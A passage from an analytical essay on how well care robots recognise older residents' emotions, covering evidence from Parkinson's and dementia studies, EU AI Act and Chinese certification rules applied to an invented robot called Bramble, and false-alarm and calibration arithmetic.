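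People also have trouble recognizing emotions in the faces of patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. In *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, 15 raters watched videos of 24 people with Alzheimer's, 24 with Parkinson's and 24 healthy people, all posing emotions. The raters identified fewer of the emotions in both groups of patients than in the healthy group.

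MECO, the recent dataset with older adults' own reports of their emotions, covers a milder stage. Its 42 participants were aged 57 to 85, and 15 of them had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that still allows independent living. Chen and colleagues point out that people with this condition may show little on their faces while their bodies react strongly. They trained fairly simple software on video, brain waves and heart signals to predict which of five emotions participants had reported after watching a film clip. For people who were not in the training data, the best unweighted accuracy was 25.9%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The results combine participants with and without impairment, so they don't show how much the impairment contributed to the low accuracy.

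### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease makes movements slower and smaller, including those of the face. *The Story behind the Mask*, a review, describes effects ranging from less blinking to a fixed, mask-like face. It quotes the neurologist William Gowers, who called the typical expression "anxious and fixed", describing stiff muscles with a word that judges mood.

People with Parkinson's disease may feel as much emotion as healthy people even when their faces show less. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* describes an experiment by Simons and colleagues in which patients watching amusing videos showed less expression than healthy people but reported similar amusement. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* reports that when Simons and colleagues surprised people with a gift at the end of a study, 73% of the patients smiled, compared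 with 84% of the healthy people. Only 36% of the patients produced a smile that reached the eyes.

The more severe a person's facial masking from Parkinson's disease, the more often other people, including clinicians, see them as depressed, apathetic, anxious or bored, regardless of their actual state (*Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* reviews the evidence). This undermines the remedy of adding patients to the training data, at least if onlookers supply the labels.

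The disease also affects the voice. According to Biassoni et al., between 75% and 90% of patients develop a vocal impairment, which can alter breathing, articulation and the melody of speech. Their speech can become flat and quiet, as sad speech tends to be.

Sechidis, Fusaroli and colleagues (2021), in *A machine learning perspective on the emotional content of Parkinsonian speech*, tested whether software mistakes the effects of Parkinson's on speech for sadness. They trained it on public collections of emotional speech to tell happy voices from sad ones, then ran it on speech from Parkinson's patients and matched healthy people. It rated the patients' speech as more negative, and the more impaired the speech was, the more likely the software was to classify it as sad.

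Depression is common in Parkinson's disease, so some of these patients may well have been sad. But the link with the severity of their speech impairment suggests that the software was largely responding to the disease. This setup is close to that of a care robot trained on a standard corpus and deployed among residents. Random mistakes tend to average out over a week of recordings, but a robot that classifies stiff voices as sad will repeat the error consistently, so averaging won't remove it.

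### People the datasets exclude

The studies above don't show how well systems read emotion in other groups, because the researchers left those groups out. MECO excluded people with severe neurological disorders, including diseases of the brain's blood vessels, and people whose communication problems would have hindered the procedure. EMPATHIC required fluent speech. Each rule makes sense for collecting clean data but excludes most people with aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke.

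The best recent recognisers rely partly on a transcript, but a person with aphasia may say "yes" and mean "no", or repeat one phrase for everything, so the software could misjudge their emotion even from an accurate transcript. If a stroke has also weakened one side of the person's face, the software could misread their expression too. A robot might still do reasonably well from tone of voice alone, but its maker would have to test that separately on people in care.

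Some autistic users of therapy robots express emotions with unfamiliar timing or intensity, and non-autistic observers may mislabel them. The person's own account, or that of someone who knows them well, would be a better standard for the labels.

Researchers can test emotion recognition on people like those in care. *The INTERSPEECH 2018 computational paralinguistics challenge* (2018) included one task on four basic emotions in the speech of disabled people and another in which speakers rated how positive they felt. A care robot's maker would need to combine the two by having disabled people rate their own feelings.

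### Tests with machines in use

The most convincing evidence for premise 6 would come from a study in a care home that compared a robot's emotion labels with residents' own reports, or with the judgment of carers who know them. EMPATHIC provides some of this evidence. It recorded older people in live conversation and compared the software's labels with those of trained annotators, but the people were healthy, they talked to a coach on a screen rather than a robot, and the labels recorded only how they sounded or looked.

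*Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) tested ready-made models of facial expression, smiles and the sentiment of words on videos of older people talking to a person or a virtual avatar. The models' outputs showed only limited agreement with human labels and were only weakly consistent with one another. Some inconsistency is natural, since people smile while telling sad stories. A robot that combines such signals into one label still needs a basis beyond the signals themselves for choosing between them when they conflict.

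*Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) tested a companion robot in the right setting, a senior care facility. Ten older adults who lived there talked with Ryan, a robot designed for people with depression and dementia. One version of Ryan recognised emotion from people's faces and the sentiment of what they said, and adapted its replies, while the other followed a script.

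The study aimed to find out how well the robot engaged people, not whether it judged their feelings correctly. The scripted Ryan also had no facial expressions, so if residents preferred the other version, they may have been responding to its face. Even if both versions had the same facial expressions, a preference would be weak evidence of accurate recognition, because a warm reply can please someone the robot has wrongly judged to be sad.

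The researchers could turn such a trial into a test of recognition by having the robot record its label at random moments and then, before it responds, ask the resident how she feels. A carer could separately rate the resident's emotion without seeing the robot's label. With only ten residents, the result would be as uncertain as a score from IEMOCAP's ten actors, but it would come from people in care.

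### Learning one resident's habits

A robot maker could reply that a companion robot only has to recognize the emotions of the person it lives with. Over months, it could learn that her resting face looks stern and that she goes quiet when her hip hurts. Good carers learn such things, and the study of college students' voices gave the idea some support.

MECO may support this less strongly than its results suggest. Chen and colleagues trained software on the first 60% of each participant's recordings and tested it on the last 20%. Unweighted accuracy on the five emotions was 65.8%, compared with 25.9% for new people. But the training and test parts came from the same viewings, at most a few minutes apart, and the participant had given a single label for the whole clip. The software could therefore score well by recognising that someone was still sitting as she had been two minutes earlier.

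One result suggests that this happened. Head position and movement alone, without information about expression, gave 52.5% accuracy for familiar people and 22.7% for new ones. People may have personal ways of holding their heads when they are sad, but posture within a single viewing is a simpler explanation. MECO could show which explanation is right, because each participant came for three sessions more than 24 hours apart, so software trained on the first two could be tested on the third.

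Adapting a robot to one resident also requires labels for that resident's emotions. The best source is usually her own answers, collected on many days and at different times, including bad days. If she can't answer, the labels have to come from a carer who knows her or from a trained observer. This is already possible for pain, since the coders who rated the photographs in the dementia study used methods that clinicians have validated for people with severe dementia. The robot's own guesses can't replace these labels, because training on them would reinforce its mistakes.

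The states that matter most will have the fewest labels. Suppose a resident answers five questions a day for three months, which is a lot to ask, and is frightened on 1% of those occasions. The robot then has about 450 labels, of which four or five are examples of fear. Its maker would need to reserve some of those few fear examples for testing.

Without any emotion labels, a robot could still learn what is usual for a resident and alert staff that she has spoken less this week than last. The alert would describe only her behaviour, and staff could ask her the reason. Even this is harder with a progressive illness, because her usual behaviour changes. If Parkinson's disease stiffens her face and flattens her voice over six months, the robot will detect a real change, though her mood may be the same.

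## What certification rules ask of an emotion-recognising robot

None of the studies so far compared a care robot's emotion labels with what residents said they felt. Whether a manufacturer must do this before selling a robot depends on the law. The European Union has the most detailed rules. China, where most of the robots described at the start are in use, has recently taken a different approach.

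### What a certificate asserts

In product law, a certificate means that a product meets specified requirements, which is a narrower claim than a promise that it works. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements, a definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces. The maker states what the product is for, and an assessor, who may be the maker itself, checks the product and its documents against the requirements for that purpose.

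Scientific validity matters for certification only if a requirement covers it. A polygraph can pass every electrical safety test whether or not it can detect lies. Likewise, if a rule only requires makers to declare their software's accuracy, a maker that honestly declares a poor figure has complied.

Bramble, an invented robot, illustrates what the AI Act requires. It is a soft tabletop companion for care homes in France. It labels residents' tone of voice as neutral, sad, angry or happy, responds with music or conversation, and writes a daily mood log for staff. Its maker's only evidence is 78% accuracy on IEMOCAP in a speaker-independent test.

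### Which systems count as emotion recognition

The Act's final text, published by the Council of the European Union, defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Recital 18*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists happiness, sadness and anger among its examples. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or a whisper, unless the system uses that expression to infer an emotion.

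Biometric data here means data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The system need not identify the person, and Recital 14 mentions emotion recognition as one use of such data. Bramble's voice analysis therefore falls within the definition.

Software that analyses only words may fall outside the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat inferring emotion from written text as non-biometric. Transcribed speech is less clear. This boundary is slightly odd, because the studies of daily life found that words revealed more about people's feelings than tone of voice did.

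Because the Act excludes pain, software designed to detect pain in the resident whose hip kept her awake would not be an emotion recognition system, but Bramble is one when it labels her "sad". Its maker could not easily avoid this classification by renaming the label "low energy", because a product's purpose under the Act also depends on its sales material, and Bramble is sold with a brochure promising that it will notice loneliness. Claiming only that residents "sound sad" probably would not help either, because the software would still be identifying an emotion from the voice. A log entry such as "spoke quietly this morning" could fall outside the definition.

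Annex III of the EU AI Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics as high-risk. Makers of some listed systems can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. A daily record of a named resident's mood looks very much like profiling. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's transparency guidelines also treat emotion recognition as high-risk wherever the Act does not ban it.

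Recital 44 of the Act records legislators' serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems. It lists their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their review. A recital explains a law but does not create duties. In its binding provisions, the Act responds to these concerns by banning the systems in workplaces and education, and it classifies most other uses as high-risk.

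A second concern behind the choice of settings is that the imbalance of power at work and in education could lead to unfair treatment, according to the part of the recital reproduced by DATUREX (2024), a data protection consultancy. Care residents depend heavily on the people who run the home, so this reasoning could have covered them too. The case for treating them differently is that a resident may benefit from someone noticing her distress, although that benefit depends on the robot being right.

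### The dates in force in December 2026

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most high-risk requirements would apply. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
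| High-risk requirements for Annex III systems such as Bramble | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI that is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A French home can therefore buy Bramble in December 2026 even if its maker has not shown an assessor that the robot meets the AI Act's accuracy requirements. Other laws, including those on data protection and product safety, still apply.

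The transition may last much longer for robots that reach the market early. If the maker lawfully sells one Bramble before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include a robot designed for municipal care homes, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

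This gives Bramble's maker a reason to keep the recogniser trained on American actors rather than improve it. Replacing it with one trained on older French speakers would probably count as a significant change and make that model subject to all the requirements.

### Bramble's 78%, clause by clause

If the maker instead launches Bramble in 2028, the requirements apply. Those most relevant to its test score are in Articles 9, 10, 13 and 15.

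Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. The Omnibus changed parts of it but kept the quality criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4. Under paragraph 2, the maker has to state its assumptions about what the data measure and look for gaps in the data. Bramble's maker would have to write that it treats students' impressions of actors as a guide to residents' feelings. An assessor could then question that specific assumption.

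Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and statistically appropriate for the people on whom the maker intends the system to be used. The data need only be "sufficiently" representative, and several datasets together may satisfy the requirement, but Bramble's maker has only IEMOCAP, whose ten actors do not represent French care residents. Bramble therefore appears to fail the requirement.

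Under paragraph 4, the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. IEMOCAP's studio recordings are a poor match for a French lounge with the television on.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no threshold or method of measurement. Even if a 22% error rate held in the care home, it might be acceptable for choosing a song but not for compiling a mood log. The maker must also declare the accuracy and the metric in the instructions. "78% weighted accuracy, four emotions, IEMOCAP" would be truthful but would not establish that Bramble is accurate enough for residents.

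Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the accuracy that the maker tested and, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups. A nurse reading Bramble's instructions should therefore be able to see that nobody tested it on people with Parkinson's disease. Article 9 requires the maker to test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose, and to consider effects on vulnerable people. But the maker chooses the threshold, so it could set a low one and try to defend it.

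The Omnibus allows makers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data would not work. Health records could therefore help Bramble's maker check for unequal errors, such as whether the software labels stiff, quiet voices "sad".

These clauses require much of the evidence for premises 5 and 6, which concern new recordings and people in care, and some of the evidence for premise 7, which concerns whether the accuracy is enough. They require much less for premise 4, because they don't specify whether the correct answer is an observer's label or the resident's own report. A maker could record hundreds of residents in their own homes, have students label every clip, never ask the residents how they felt, and still have a good case under Article 10.

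An assessor who took *Recital 44* seriously could demand more, reasoning that accuracy in "inferring emotions" must mean accuracy about emotions. That interpretation is sensible, but the articles do not state it, so two assessors could reasonably reach different decisions about the same robot.

### Telling residents about the software

Article 50 already applies to Bramble. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, an organisation using an emotion recognition system must clearly tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, at the latest when they first encounter it. The information must also meet accessibility requirements. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that this duty falls on the organisation, not on individual employees acting under its instructions. So the care home must inform residents, not the nurse who switches Bramble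 on.

A resident with dementia may forget the explanation by the afternoon, and Article 50 does not expressly require anyone to repeat it. It also does not require the home to tell her how often Bramble is wrong. The home must also inform her visitors if Bramble analyses their voices. The duty does not apply to a family that buys the robot for a grandmother's flat, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

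### When the maker can assess itself

Makers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance. Biometric systems have a stricter rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 43* page. If Bramble's maker has fully applied harmonised standards, it can either assess its own compliance or use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. If those standards do not exist, or the maker applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it has followed common specifications issued by the Commission.

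Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its *Official Journal*, a maker that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Omnibus cited delays in preparing these standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. AESIA, Spain's AI authority, presents the advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline* as provisional until the standards are approved. As of July 2026, makers therefore had no complete set of standards on which to base a self-assessment.

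An outside assessment could make a considerable difference to Bramble. The notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the maker's tests inadequate. The Omnibus also created codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess, including emotion recognition (AIB 0203) and systems that process signals and audio (AIH 0202). An assessor with both codes should notice that the 78% on IEMOCAP was measured on acted English.

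Once suitable standards exist, the maker can avoid this scrutiny by applying them and assessing itself. Self-assessment could still be demanding if the standards require tests on the intended users. But if they mainly require good records and a declared accuracy figure, a maker could follow them carefully and still know little about how well the robot recognises residents' emotions.

Adapting a robot to one resident complicates certification further, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so Bramble's maker could describe in advance how the robot will learn a resident's usual voice. Article 15 would also require the maker to limit feedback loops, in which the robot later trains on its own biased outputs.

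### When Bramble hears the staff

Article 5 prohibits using AI to infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). Read very literally, this could ban Bramble altogether, because the care home's residents live in its nurses' workplace.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the ban's purpose. The recital is about the power employers and schools have over workers and students. The Commission's guidelines also allow a call centre to track its customers' emotions, even though the customers are speaking to people at work. By the same reasoning, the ban does not prevent a care home from using Bramble on residents.

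The rules apply differently to nurses. Suppose a nurse says loudly, "You need to drink something, Mrs Laurent!" because Mrs Laurent is hard of hearing, and Bramble labels the voice "angry". The home is then using AI to infer an employee's emotion at work. Bramble's maker may not have broken the ban, since it did not sell the robot for that purpose, but the ban also covers use. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a larger company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

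Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* concludes that organisations using such systems need safeguards to avoid detecting workers' emotional states. For Bramble, the obvious safeguard is a filter that recognises the resident's voice and discards all others before the emotion software runs. The filter would need a stored sample of her voice and would sometimes make mistakes. If staff spoke 300 times a day near the robot and the filter mistook 2% of those remarks for the resident's, Bramble would label a staff member's emotion six times a day, or about 2,200 times a year, and record those labels in the resident's mood log.

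Deleting such labels afterwards would limit the harm but not undo the inference. A safer design would analyse speech only when the resident presses a button or is alone with the robot. Bramble would then have much less speech to analyse, because many residents talk mostly to staff.

The Commission's guidelines interpret the exception narrowly and do not extend it to general monitoring of stress or well-being at work. The home might still argue that the exception covers Bramble, since an angry voice could be a sign that someone is mistreating a resident, and protecting residents from abuse is certainly a safety reason. But the maker did not design Bramble to detect abuse, and its 78% would be a very weak basis for suspecting a nurse who was only trying to make herself heard. A home with good reason to listen for shouting could use a loud-voice detector that does not infer emotion, subject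 to employment and privacy law.

### When the robot becomes a medical device

Whether EU law treats a robot as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states in the labels, instructions and advertising. A robot that "keeps residents company" is normally not a medical device, but one that "detects depression" or "monitors the progress of dementia" is, because diagnosing and monitoring disease are medical purposes. The robot in Hefei, which reports on older people's mental health, would be hard to sell in the EU only as a companion.

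Under the Medical Device Regulation as adopted in 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher and must be assessed by a notified body. The Commission proposed changes to the regulation in December 2025, so makers should check the current classes. If a product is both a regulated medical device and an emotion recogniser listed in Annex III of the AI Act, under the Omnibus its maker must use the medical device procedure, and that assessment must include the AI Act's requirements.

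Medical device law comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a validity argument like Kane's. In its 2020 guidance on software, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group asks makers to show three things: that the software's output is associated with the medical condition, that the software reliably produces this output from its input, and that it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. For a version of Bramble sold to detect depression, the 78% would be weak evidence for the second and no evidence for the others.

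Even this would not establish that the robot recognises feelings from moment to moment. A resident's voice over several weeks could be a useful sign of depression even if most individual "sad" labels were wrong. A maker can also avoid the medical requirements by promising less, so a companion robot with much the same microphone can be sold on weaker evidence.

### Two standards with reassuring names

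ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers robots that move around as servants, physically assist people or carry them. Bramble stays on a table, so it fits none of these types well. The standard addresses hazards such as collisions, trapped fingers and battery faults, and it requires makers to control the risk of harm from a robot's wrong decisions.

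A misjudged emotion could therefore matter under ISO 13482 if it made a mobile robot drive towards a frightened resident who is unsteady on her feet. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy for recognising fear. A certificate of compliance is evidence that a robot is physically safe, but not that it labels emotions accurately.

IEEE 7014-2024 is closer to the subject. It sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy", meaning those that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other affective states. Following these practices could lead a maker to consider whether residents understand what the robot does and who might be harmed by a mistake. But the standard does not set a minimum accuracy, so following it would show that the maker worked carefully without showing that the robot is usually right.

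### China's rules for humanlike AI

China's measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, including care and companionship. They seem to cover a companion robot that talks with residents in this way. The measures also encourage using the technology to provide companionship for older people.

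The December 2025 draft required systems to be able to detect emotional distress or dependency, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final text, translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), contains no general duty to assess every user's emotions. Article 13 requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly. If they discover extreme emotional swings, they must generate calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If they discover a threat to life, such as a suicide attempt, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

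The measures still make recognition necessary, because a provider cannot respond to extreme emotion without noticing it. But they set no minimum accuracy, and some duties begin only when the provider discovers a problem, so a robot that missed most distress would trigger them less often. The safety assessment partly makes up for this. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must submit one to the provincial internet regulator before launch and that it must cover how they identify users in extreme situations. A regulator could use it to ask for test results from older people, but the measures do not specify such a test.

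Providers must also find and correct systematic errors, which could include labelling care-home residents' impaired voices "sad". Unless another law provides otherwise, they need a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. This consent rule protects residents, but it makes it harder to adapt a robot to people who cannot give consent.

Article 15 gives older users some specific protections, including prominent risk warnings, guidance on healthy use and prompt help with questions, but none of these concerns the accuracy of the robot's inferences. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, discuss the measures alongside new ethics review rules and a standards system that covers the physical safety of humanoid robots and liability for them. Latham & Watkins add that the ethics rules call for expert review of certain high-risk activities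 that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Such a review might consider whether an emotion label is scientifically justified, but approval would not by itself supply the evidence.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal certificate for emotion recognition. New York and California have laws on AI companions, but *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) finds that the American approach reserves legal intervention for extremes such as suicide and self-harm. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate a robot intended to diagnose or treat a disease. For other robots, the most relevant federal check on an accuracy claim may be the law against deceptive advertising. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing on general content had found 53%. The commission said Workado had developed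 the software for academic writing. A seller that advertised Bramble to American care homes as "78% accurate", without mentioning that the test used actors, would risk a similar complaint.

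## The evidence a claim about a resident's feelings would need

Under the rules, Bramble's maker largely decides how accurate the robot must be. Premise 7 concerns this threshold, which depends on what the robot does with each label. To consider this premise on its own, suppose that the other six hold and that Bramble recognises residents' feelings as well as good software recognises the acted emotions in IEMOCAP.

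### What a wrong label costs

| What Bramble does when it detects sadness | Cost of a mistake | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks more gently | an oddly soft reply | the resident, immediately |
| Suggests music or a walk | an unwanted offer | the resident, by refusing |
| Alerts a carer | a wasted visit, or distress that nobody notices | the carer, but only if there was an alert |
| Writes to a health record | a false symptom that may affect treatment | possibly nobody |

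For the first two uses, the maker hardly needs to prove accuracy. It could test whether residents like the result, since a robot that is often wrong about sadness may still be pleasant company. The main exception is when the robot plays a song each time a resident groans in pain, because people nearby may assume that someone is looking after her.

Errors in a health record last longer and can mislead people who were not in the room. According to *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia*, pain in people with dementia can appear as a change in behaviour, and behavioural symptoms may contribute to inappropriate use of antipsychotic drugs. If Bramble's log contains the entry "angry" on eleven days in a month, a doctor might treat the resident for anger when the resident needed painkillers.

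### Fifteen correct alarms and 78 false ones

Suppose a robot alerts a carer whenever its recogniser labels a resident "sad". The recogniser is right on 76% of clips in each of four classes, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. It then catches 76% of the sad clips (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels 8% of the other clips "sad", so it correctly raises no alarm on 92% of those other clips (its specificity).

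A home with about 40 residents that had Bramble check each of them every half hour for 12 hours would make roughly 1,000 checks a day. If residents were in real distress at 20 of those checks, the robot would raise

0.76 × 20 ≈ 15 correct alarms and 0.08 × 980 ≈ 78 false ones.

The positive predictive value is 15/93, or about 16%. Bramble would also miss about five of the 20 cases, yet it would be right on 92% of all checks.

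Accuracy usually falls on new recordings. If it fell in the care home to a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 85%, there would be 10 correct alarms and 147 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 6%.

The 2% rate of distress is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. *Care provider interaction and psychological well-being of persons living with dementia* (Lee, Yang and Lee, 2023) analysed 258 videos of 30 care residents in South Korea during meals, personal care and leisure activities. Coders judged emotion every five seconds and counted 1.72 negative and 10.10 positive expressions a minute, so roughly 14% of the five-second intervals were negative. By contrast, annotators heard sadness or tension in only 0.3% of the EMPATHIC recordings of healthy older people.

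| Share of checks with distress | Correct alarms at 76% and 92% | Correct alarms at 50% and 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 1% |
| 2% | 16% | 6% |
| 14% | 61% | 35% |

The last row is probably too optimistic for an alert system, because Lee and colleagues' coders counted any visible anger, anxiety, fear or sadness, much of which would not have required a carer to come. The rate also varies with the activity. In *Nurturing Attentiveness*, care-home residents with advanced dementia showed discomfort in 37.5% of five-minute video sections during personal care, when a carer was already with them.

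Existing screening tools also produce many false alarms when a condition is rare. A delirium questionnaire in *Detecting delirium in nursing home residents* had a specificity of 94%, but only three of the eight residents it flagged had delirium. PainChek, an app that combines an AI scan of the face with a carer's checklist, had a positive predictive value of 38.3% for severe pain among 103 American nursing-home residents. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, attribute this low value to the small number of severe cases. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

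A positive predictive value of 16%, or about five false alarms for each correct one, may be acceptable. If each false alarm takes a carer five minutes, the home spends about 26 minutes on false alarms for every distressed resident it finds, and six and a half hours a day in total. That could be worthwhile if those residents were frightened and alone, but not if they were mildly fed up. At 6%, the home would spend about an hour and a quarter on false alarms for each distressed resident it finds.

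### Ignored alarms and unnoticed distress

This calculation assumes that staff keep responding to alarms, which experience in intensive care gives reason to doubt. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of nurses exposed to frequent, mostly false alarms. In one study, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review also describes deaths after staff switched off alarms or failed to respond to them. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms require action, and Bramble's share would be lower still, at 16%.

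Nurses seem to have more alarm fatigue when a larger share of their alarms needs no action. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average alarm-fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who put that share below 30% and 35.4 among those who put it above 70%. This doesn't prove that the alarms caused the fatigue, because fatigued nurses may also notice useless alarms more. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites an observational study in which nurses responded more slowly after more exposure to such alarms, but its own correlations between alarm fatigue and reasons for missed care were weak.

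Care homes have fewer machines than intensive care units, but each carer looks after more people. *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* describes a setting where each nursing assistant oversees 8 to 13 residents and many alarms can go off at once in the morning. An assistant with ten residents would get about 22 Bramble alarms a day, and fewer than four would be correct.

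An imperfect monitor can still help if it replaces other work. Staff in *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* complained that night-time monitors sent late or false alarms, but they also said the monitors saved them unnecessary visits to residents' rooms and noticed that residents slept better. Bramble's alerts would mostly add visits, unless staff began to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a resident was fine. Relying on Bramble in this way would save time but make each missed case more dangerous.

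Staff already miss a good deal of suffering. Among the older hospital patients with dementia in *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults*, 62.4% showed signs of pain, and only 20.3% of those were receiving painkillers on admission. Patients with more signs of pain were also more likely to die in the short term, although this does not show that untreated pain caused the deaths. Treating pain reduced agitation in a nursing-home trial analysed in *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*. The Mental Elf, a mental-health research blog, advises caution about the original results because the trial lacked proper blinding.

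Bramble's performance should therefore be compared with what staff notice now. In *Detection of delirium by nurses among long-term care residents with dementia*, bedside nurses identified only 14 of 108 cases of delirium (13%) in the first round of observations. Delirium is a medical condition, not a feeling, so this figure doesn't measure how well nurses notice sadness. But it suggests that even a mediocre detector might find distress that staff miss, and a maker could test this by comparing how much distress staff find with and without the robot.

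### A study that could support the alerts

Such a test needs a precise claim. Bramble's maker might propose that the robot "alerts staff when a resident of a French care home is distressed enough to want someone to come". That claim excludes mild sadness and determines whom to recruit and where. The participants must include people with dementia, Parkinson's disease, stroke and hearing loss in roughly the proportions found in such homes. The robot would stand where staff would normally put it, with the television on if it usually is.

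The researchers would choose the software and the alarm threshold before the study and leave them unchanged. As in the test suggested for Ryan, they would compare the robot's labels at random moments with the resident's own answer or a trained observer's independent rating. The moments have to be random because researchers who followed up only the alarms would not find the distress that Bramble missed.

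They should then publish the full confusion matrix, overall and for each group. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* describes the full matrix as necessary for a fair evaluation. An overall sensitivity of 76% could mean 85% for four fifths of the distress episodes and 40% for the remaining fifth, which come from residents with Parkinson's disease.

STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic AI, covers much of this. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists among its subjects the origin of the data, the labelling procedure, testing on outside data and fairness. Papers on diagnostic AI often omit the choice of threshold, missing data, results by group and uncertainty, according to *TRIAGE*. Good reporting lets a care home see whether anyone tested the robot on people like its residents, but it doesn't make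 the study itself good.

#### Confidence and the option to give no answer

The study should also check calibration, which means that the robot's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the checks on which Bramble gives distress a probability of 80%, about 80% should involve distress. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a common summary, the expected calibration error. Researchers group the predictions by confidence and calculate

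ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total.

A recogniser can be well calibrated on IEMOCAP but badly calibrated in a care home just because sadness is rarer there. About a fifth of the clips in the usual IEMOCAP benchmark are sad, so the odds of sadness before hearing a clip are 1 to 4. Suppose the recogniser gives a clip a 67% probability of sadness, or odds of about 2 to 1. The sound of the clip has then multiplied the odds by about 8. In a home where only 2% of checks involve sadness, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same evidence raises the probability to only about 14%. The maker can correct for this if it knows how common sadness is in the home, and if sad clips and other clips each sound the same there as in IEMOCAP.

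Bramble also needs the option to give no answer. In selective prediction, a model that is too uncertain abstains and passes the case on, for instance to a human expert (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). It can abstain, for example, when the entropy of its probabilities exceeds a chosen limit. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that a single score isn't enough to decide where an uncertain case should go, because the expression may be ambiguous or the recording may be unlike the training data. Bramble could respond to ambiguity by asking the resident a question. If the television drowned out her voice, Bramble should make no judgement.

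Abstaining helps least when the model is confidently wrong, as the face recognisers often were with older people. The study should therefore report how often Bramble abstains for each group. A robot that rarely answers for residents with Parkinson's disease avoids mistakes about them but is of little use to them.

#### After the sale

Residents' health, the software and the rooms all change, so testing has to continue after the robot is on sale. The PainChek app is evidence that data can be collected on a very large scale. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,125,022 routine assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, using data that the company supplied. But these records contain the app's own scores without an independent judgement of each resident's pain, so we cannot tell from them how often the app is right. Bramble's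 maker would have to keep checking a small random sample of moments, including ones without an alarm, against residents' answers or trained observers' judgements.

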